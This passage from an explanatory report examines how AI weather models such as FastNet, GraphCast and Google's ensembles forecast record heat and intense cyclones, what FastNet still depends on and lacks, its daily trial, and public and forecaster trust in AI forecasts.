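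Scoring only the records also leaves out false alarms. A model that forecast a record every day would miss no records. To address this, Zhang and colleagues ran other tests, including one on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES still had the lower errors.

Zhang then took part in a second study, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which scored all the models against the same analyses for 2022. The figures for heat records combine lead times from one to ten days:

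| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per 100 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES correctly forecast 53 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora correctly forecast 27 and raised 11. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed heatwave does compared with an unnecessary warning. HRES came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, but it came last at longer lead times on a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss.

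They also recalibrated the forecasts statistically, which removes differences in how readily each model forecasts a record. The recalibrated forecasts all contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. This weakens the case for a cap as the main explanation but doesn't rule one out. The training data of GraphCast and Aurora also included some years after 2017, so a few of the "records" may have fallen within the range of that data.

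### Ensembles do better on heat

Probabilistic AI ensembles largely avoid the smoothing that weakens single AI forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. It scored the forecast probability of a record by its squared difference from the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's score by 24% and GenCast by 21%.

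Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. On 19 July 2022, for example, London was hotter than all of ECMWF's forecasts from 12 hours earlier, while GenCast gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the true value. Weather services usually correct such ensembles statistically before using them. A simple correction cut ECMWF's share of missed records to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and the AI ensembles still scored better overall.

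The choice of reference dataset matters more for records than for ordinary weather. ERA5 has about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis has 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. When measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost their clear lead, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better probability score for records at 72 hours. Wessel and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 led by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

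This is good evidence that AI can forecast record heat at least as well as a physics-based ensemble, but it covers one variable in one year. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation. Wind looks harder for AI to forecast. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's two ensembles on both ordinary and strong winds at 10 m. In three regions, the uncorrected physics-based ensemble did better at substantially more stations than the AI one did.

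### Cyclones removed from the training data

A local record isn't necessarily outside the range of a global network's training data, because a temperature that London has never had in July may be common in Seville. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test by controlling the training data.

They retrained FourCastNet after removing every state in which the pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This took out a quarter of the data and nearly all cyclones of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they trained one version on the full record and another on a record with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones kept. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.

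The two versions trained on strong cyclones forecast the storms' development fairly well but made the storms too weak. In the version trained without such cyclones, the storms almost stopped deepening near 988 hPa, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. When this version started with a storm that was already stronger, it forecast the storm to weaken. It did as well as the others on global weather and storm tracks, so ordinary scores would not have revealed the failure.

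The network could apply some of what it learned from one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data only for the western Pacific, it still forecast intense storms there, and for three of the 13 test storms it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Deep lows outside the tropics did not make up for missing tropical cyclones, probably because they form differently. A network may therefore cope with an event that is new to one region if it has learned from similar events elsewhere.

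Newer AI ensembles still have trouble with storm intensity. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested the model behind WeatherNext 2 on cyclones from 2025. It gave better probabilities of a storm's location than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But its peak winds were too weak in the early and middle parts of the forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The training data included storms at least as strong as these, so the result shows a weakness on intense storms in general.

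### What carries over to FastNet

The findings about GraphCast apply most directly to FastNet, because FastNet v1 has a similar architecture, learned from the same ERA5 data and gives a single forecast. Its baseline version would very probably also forecast too few record-breaking events and make them too mild. The new loss functions in v1.1 should reduce the part of this error caused by smoothing, but nobody has measured by how much for record-breaking events.

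Sun and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about FastNet, because FourCastNet is an older and different kind of network. They expect it to apply to other models that learn in the same way, which would include FastNet. Their cyclone experiment gives some reason to doubt Dunstan and colleagues' hope that better physical consistency will help AI models cope with unfamiliar conditions. FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones far better when its training included them, even though its winds and pressures were no more consistent. Without that training it lacked examples of strong cyclones, which a new loss function can't supply.

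The heat results from Google's ensembles don't apply to FastNet v1, which has no ensemble. They show what a probabilistic version might achieve.

FastNet's storm case studies can't show whether it can forecast extremes it has never seen. Hurricane Ian and Storm Ciarán came after the training years, so the network could not have memorised them, but both were familiar kinds of storm. In the ERA5 data that Sun and colleagues used, about one atmospheric state in 20 has a tropical storm below 970 hPa. FastNet's training years also include the destructive European winter storms Lothar in 1999 and Kyrill in 2007. Where FastNet made Ian too weak, the coarse grid is as likely a cause as any limit to extrapolation.

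The team could properly test whether FastNet can forecast unseen extremes by leaving the strongest storms out of its training data. This would take a modest amount of computing, since pre-training the coarser FastNet takes 18 processor-days, compared with about 28 to train each of Sun and colleagues' networks.

This may be a bigger problem for the UK configuration, because its detailed data covers only 2020 to 2022. If a town gets a downpour of a certain severity once in 50 years on average, a three-year record of that town has a 6% chance of including one, compared with 56% for a 41-year record. The network can also learn from downpours in other parts of the UK, but three years is still a small sample of the country's worst weather.

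### What FastNet needs from physics-based models

FastNet depends on physics-based modelling in two ways, which differ in how long they are likely to last. One is through its training data, ERA5. ERA5 is already complete for the training years, so FastNet could keep using it even if every weather service stopped running physics-based forecasts, though the record would gradually become less representative of the climate. Penny Endersby, the Met Office's chief executive, said in ECMWF's *AI weather forecasts can’t stand alone for now* that a successor, ERA6, had become a higher priority because so many developers train AI models on ERA5.

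FastNet's need for a starting state is more immediate, since every forecast requires a new one. The Met Office's analysis relies on the Global Model, so if that model were switched off, FastNet would need an analysis from elsewhere or another way to produce a starting state. Slides by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues describe a similar "hard dependency" of ECMWF's operational AI model on the centre's data assimilation system.

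### Forecasting straight from observations

ECMWF is trying to remove both dependencies with AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction). Its network trains only on observations, including satellite soundings and reports from weather stations, ships, balloons and aircraft. To make a forecast, it processes the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows and builds its own internal description of the atmosphere. It then predicts future observations on a grid.

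In November 2026, ECMWF reported that a prototype was running in real time at two resolutions, about 100 km and about 30 km. It can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations arriving, and could in principle be updated every hour or even every half hour. But it has to deal with late, missing and faulty data, and so far uses only some of the available observations.

ECMWF says experiments on past cases have produced skilful medium-range forecasts. "Skilful" usually means better than a simple guess such as the seasonal average, which is much easier than beating forecasts that start from an analysis. In 2024, Alexe and colleagues described an early version, GraphDOP, as skilful up to five days ahead.

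Aardvark Weather, which Allen, Markou and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, also starts from observations. Scott Hosking of the FastNet team was a co-author. Aardvark's global forecasts beat those of an operational physics-based model on several variables and lead times, and its forecasts for individual weather stations were skilful up to ten days ahead. It doesn't need a physics-based model to supply its starting state, but it still depends on one indirectly because it was trained using ERA5. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes a similar approach for the United States, in which a network takes in raw observations and learns to predict an observation-based analysis.

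Learning directly from observations does not solve the problem of extremes, and could make it worse. Two of the satellite instruments that AI-DOP uses, IASI and CrIS, first reached orbit in 2006 and 2011. A network that relies on such instruments has fewer years of data to learn from than one trained on ERA5, and so fewer extreme events.

### Complement or replace?

The evidence supports running both AI and physics-based models for now. FastNet v1 needs an analysis to start from, and single AI forecasts miss many records that HRES predicts. Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models tend to get the same record events wrong, which is a reason to keep the Global Model as a safeguard.

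Combining AI and physics-based models can also improve ordinary forecasts. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) found that steering the large-scale weather in ECMWF's physics-based model towards ECMWF's AI forecast improved the model's scores on most measures.

Physics-based forecasts may not always be necessary, though. Endersby said in the same interview that the Met Office couldn't yet switch off its physical model, "although I think we might eventually". She wondered how long a service would have to run an AI model before it could trust the results on extremes. AI ensembles have already overturned part of the argument for using physics-based models to forecast heat, but the argument still holds for wind and the strongest cyclones. The record tests didn't include rain.

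Dale's point about artificial training data may remain valid for longer than the other arguments. One promising way to improve AI forecasts of grey swans is to train networks on extreme events that physics-based models have simulated but nobody has observed. If that works, a weather service might no longer need a physics-based model for its daily forecast, but it would still need one to simulate those events. The Met Office would have good reason to reconsider its position if an AI ensemble that started from observations could match the Global Model on severe storms unlike any in its training data.

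## Is FastNet used in public forecasts, and what must happen first?

The Met Office does not use FastNet in its public forecasts. As of late 2026, it runs the model every day as a research trial and publishes a sample of the output. It has described in general terms the evidence it wants before FastNet goes into service, but has not published a date for this or a score that the model must reach. The first version also lacks things that a public forecast needs, including rain, detail between its six-hour steps and a measure of uncertainty.

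### The daily trial

Each day, FastNet starts from the same Met Office analysis as the Global Model. The Met Office publishes FastNet's map of temperature and wind beside the Global Model's 72-hour forecast of the same variables, along with a map of the analysis. It calls this a "non-operational trial", tells readers not to use the output commercially or to make decisions, and warns that images may sometimes be missing.

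The FastNet team scored a full year of forecasts without waiting a year by running the model on past weather data from 2022. A live trial is slower, but it tests conditions that this replay left out. In a live trial, the starting state contains only the observations that arrived in time, while the replay also included later ones that helped FastNet. The forecast also has to be ready on schedule, even when a satellite feed fails or a computer breaks down.

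A live trial tests FastNet on weather that hasn't happened yet, so the developers can't adjust the model to suit it. With a past year, they can try many settings and keep the one that scores best, but that score may partly reflect the peculiarities of that year. Forecasters also learn more from a live trial, because they have to decide whether to believe FastNet before they know the outcome.

The Met Office's own system keeps changing too. It was upgraded in early 2026, long after the forecasts in the 2022 comparison, and the Met Office's *Climate newsletter* (2026) calls the upgrade its most significant in more than three years. The Met Office says the upgrade made its forecasts of rain and snow more realistic and improved its guidance on cloud and fog. FastNet v1 forecasts none of these. The upgrade may also have changed the analyses that FastNet starts from, and comparing FastNet's scores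 before and after would show whether it copes with such changes.

A live trial is a poor test of how well a model forecasts rare weather. A storm that occurs on average once in ten years has a 10% chance of occurring during a one-year trial and a 27% chance during a three-year trial. Even more common severe weather gives small samples. One model might beat another over a winter only by giving good warning of five damaging storms instead of four. The Met Office therefore plans both real-time and retrospective tests.

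### What the public release allows

Anyone can download the trained v1.1 network. The Met Office and The Alan Turing Institute released its weights, the numbers set during training, under the Open Government Licence, which allows free reuse, including for commercial purposes, if the user credits the source. The scripts that run the network have a stricter licence, the GNU Affero General Public License. Anyone who modifies them and offers the result as an online service has to share the modified code.

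The release supports forecasting but not further training. A user supplies a starting state, and the network produces a forecast on a single NVIDIA A100 graphics processor or an ordinary processor. The developers suggest comparing FastNet with other models, studying past storms, and altering the starting state to see how the forecast changes. Siegert's comparison of five AI models is an example of the independent testing the release makes possible.

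The developers say the release is not intended for operational forecasting, safety-critical decisions or public warnings. The Open Government Licence doesn't forbid these uses, so a company could probably sell forecasts made with FastNet, but this would go against the developers' advice.

FastNet v1.1 lacks training support, so another weather service that wanted to train it further on its own analyses, as NOAA did with GraphCast, would have to write or adapt the training software itself. Version 2 may be easier to adapt because it will use the open-source Anemoi framework.

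### What the Met Office wants to see first

The Met Office says that AI forecasts must meet the same scientific standards as its other forecasts and warnings. According to its project page, the forecasts must stay physically realistic, the Met Office must evaluate them rigorously and understand their limitations, and people must keep appropriate oversight. Daub and colleagues say FastNet also needs further testing on forecasts that start from operational analyses.

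The Met Office tests upgrades to its physics-based models in a parallel suite. Its *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* describes how an upgrade runs alongside the existing system before going live. FastNet's daily run resembles a parallel suite, but the Met Office still classes it as research.

These principles don't show how close FastNet is to meeting them. The Met Office's AI strategy aims to establish criteria for designing machine-learning models and frameworks for assessing their quality, but the Met Office hasn't published such criteria for FastNet. In 2024, the Turing set a 12-month target for giving forecasters a model to evaluate, not for using one in public forecasts.

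A useful criterion would name the variables, lead times, observations and length of the trial. For example, the Met Office could run FastNet from live analyses for two winters and require its wind errors at weather stations to be no larger than the Global Model's. FastNet could also be required to miss no more gales and raise no more false alarms than the Global Model. Publishing the criterion before the trial would prevent anyone from choosing the measures on which FastNet happened to do best.

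The Met Office has reasons not to set a fixed pass mark while the model is still changing. A requirement based only on RMSE could also favour blurred forecasts, so the Met Office would need to choose several measures and decide how to weigh them. But even a provisional list of requirements would let outsiders follow the model's progress.

### What FastNet doesn't yet provide

The Met Office's website shows forecast maps of cloud cover, precipitation, temperature, wind, gusts and surface pressure. Of these, FastNet v1.1 can supply temperature, average wind and pressure. Gusts are a serious omission because these short peaks in the wind cause much of a storm's damage. The experimental UK configuration adds rain but underestimates the heaviest falls. Scott Hosking of the Turing told the BBC weather presenter Derek Brockway, in *Could AI cost me my job as a weather forecaster?*, that AI still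 had some way to go with the intense rain that often causes flash floods.

With a six-hour step, FastNet can miss even the day's highest temperature. Suppose it is 22 °C at noon, 26 °C at 3 pm and 22 °C at 6 pm. A perfect FastNet forecast would show 22 °C at noon and 6 pm, and a straight line between them would miss the peak by 4 °C. The developers could train the network to forecast the six-hour maximum as a separate variable, much as the UK configuration forecasts a six-hour rainfall total, but users who need to know when the peak will come would still need a shorter step.

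FastNet also needs an ensemble, because a forecaster preparing a warning must judge how likely severe weather is as well as how much harm it could do. Dunstan and colleagues say ensembles are becoming more important even at short lead times. They justify working on a single forecast partly by arguing that a good ensemble needs a good underlying model.

Consistency between variables matters because other computer programs use weather forecasts as input. Suppose the air temperature will be 3 °C and the dew point 2 °C, but FastNet forecasts them the wrong way round. Each number is only 1 °C out, so the forecast scores well. But the dew point can't normally be higher than the temperature, and a program calculating relative humidity from these numbers would get about 107% instead of 93%. It might then forecast fog in clear air.

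Simply capping the dew point at the air temperature could prevent this error. Winds that don't fit the pressure pattern are harder to correct, because real winds also depart from the idealised balance. The Met Office would therefore need to test FastNet's output in the programs that produce road, aviation and energy forecasts, as well as scoring each variable separately.

Much of this testing will have to be repeated for version 2. It will be a different network built with different software, so the trial of version 1 can't reveal all of version 2's faults. The Met Office will at least have the procedures for running an AI model every day and comparing it with the Global Model.

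### What the public thinks of AI forecasts

A more accurate forecast helps little if people ignore it. In August 2026 the Met Office reported a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults, published in *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems*. According to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*, respondents rated how confident they were in using different types of forecast for everyday and high-stakes decisions. They also rated how accurate they thought existing physics-based forecasts were and potential AI forecasts would be, for daily and severe weather.

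| | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in using them for decisions | About 80% | About 40% |
| Very confident | 30% | 11% |
| Consider them accurate | About 78% | About 45% |
| Don't know how accurate they are | Under 1% | About 20% |

The figures for "very confident" come from TechRadar's *most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*. TechRadar's totals for overall confidence, 87.7% and 49.4%, are higher than the Met Office's rounded figures, and it doesn't explain why. The gap between the two types of forecast is similar, at 38 percentage points in TechRadar's figures and 40 in the Met Office's.

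Respondents were mostly judging AI forecasting from descriptions rather than from forecasts they knew they had used. The questions were about AI forecasts the Met Office might produce in future. People could judge physics-based forecasts from years of experience with a service that also includes the work of human forecasters. Edward Pope of the Met Office, who led the study, calls the doubts about AI "rational scepticism" in the absence of direct evidence. Some respondents may have used AI forecasts without knowing it, since Google already includes them in its weather products.

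Uncertainty explains only part of the gap. Leaving out people who answered "don't know" reduces it from 33 points to about 23. Among those who gave an opinion on accuracy, about 56% (45 out of 80) thought AI forecasts would be accurate, compared with 78–79% for physics-based ones.

The Met Office worries about how a new forecasting method would affect warnings. After its red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, a survey found that 96% of people in the area knew about the warning and 97% of those had acted on it, which is about 93% of everyone there. A new method could warn of more dangerous heatwaves and still lead fewer people to act. For example, if it raised the share of these heatwaves that the Met Office warned of from 80% to 90%, but the share of people who acted on a warning fell from 93% to 80%, the average share who acted in a dangerous heatwave would fall from about 74% to 72%.

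The survey doesn't show that confidence would fall so far. People might respond differently to a Met Office warning approved by a meteorologist than to "AI forecasts" in general. The Met Office plans to repeat the survey, and could learn more by showing respondents how accurate each type of forecast had been. Regularly publishing scores from the daily trial would help build a record of that accuracy.

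### Who would answer for a warning?

Meteorologists already adjust the output of physics-based models. The Met Office's Expert Weather Hub advises on important changes to the model output and on how to refine the forecast. The Met Office expects this work to continue with AI. In the Met Office's *How will AI weather forecasts make maximum impacts for users?*, the operational meteorologist Steve Ramsdale rejects simply releasing AI output to see how people use it. Forecasters would look for biases, correct them where necessary and turn the results into advice for particular users.

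Forecasters' daily work could still change considerably. In *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, Ramsdale describes research that trains a machine-learning system on coarse weather data and an archive of past severe weather warnings. In the process he envisages, forecasters would concentrate on the hazards such a system highlighted and spend less time producing routine forecasts. This would use their time better, but the system might miss hazards unlike those in the archive, so someone would still have to look for any it missed.

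The Met Office would remain responsible for its warnings whichever model it used. It says that operational meteorologists will stay an integral part of the "forecast and warnings process", which implies that a person would still decide whether to issue a warning. FastNet's developers have ruled out using the public version as a basis for warnings.

This arrangement works only if forecasters know when to distrust FastNet. Suppose FastNet predicts that a storm will cross Cornwall, while the Global Model predicts that it will move into France. The forecaster needs to know which model has more often been right when the two disagreed. An average RMSE doesn't show this, but a long enough set of parallel forecasts could. Kirstine Dale told Brockway that physics-based models would provide a layer of validation for AI forecasts. But if forecasters always chose the Global Model when the two disagreed,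 FastNet could never improve a warning.

McGovern (2025) reports similar concerns among forecasters at the US National Weather Service, who worried about rare events, over-reliance on AI, a lack of hands-on experience and models whose workings they couldn't inspect. Some also feared that AI would replace them. But they supported new technology if it would help them serve the public. Letting forecasters use FastNet before any warning depends on it would give them hands-on experience and show them where it tends to fail.

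### Caution and the cost of waiting

A bad forecast can kill people, so there is a case for caution. "When our systems fail, there are lives at stake," the PhD student Jonas Scholz said at a workshop reported by Cambridge Zero, the University of Cambridge's climate initiative. The main evidence for FastNet's accuracy comes from forecasts rerun for a single past year, and similar models have underestimated unprecedented extremes. The Met Office also has a forecasting system that works, so it can wait until FastNet improves on it.

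Waiting also has drawbacks. If AI can provide earlier and more accurate warnings of storms, floods and heatwaves, as Brockway suggests it could, people go without them until the Met Office uses it. ECMWF and several other weather services already use AI models operationally. The public can also get AI forecasts from technology companies, without any check by the Met Office's meteorologists. The Met Office may never have complete proof that AI is reliable, because the most severe storms are rare. If one occurs every ten years, it would take about 50 years to observe five.

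How much evidence the Met Office needs before using FastNet depends on the use. Issuing warnings automatically would require strong evidence that the model predicts rare and local weather well, and that evidence is lacking. The Met Office would need much less evidence to give forecasters FastNet's maps of wind and pressure as extra guidance, while the Global Model remained the basis of the forecast. Good scores over a year or so of the live trial could be enough, provided forecasters knew the model's weaknesses.

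Delaying FastNet also does less harm than avoiding AI altogether would, because the UK can use ECMWF's AI forecasts in the meantime. FastNet v1 would probably add little to those. The UK configuration could offer detail that ECMWF's global models don't, so delaying it for long might do more harm. But its developers haven't published a comparison with the UKV, and until they do, forecasters have no good reason to rely on it.
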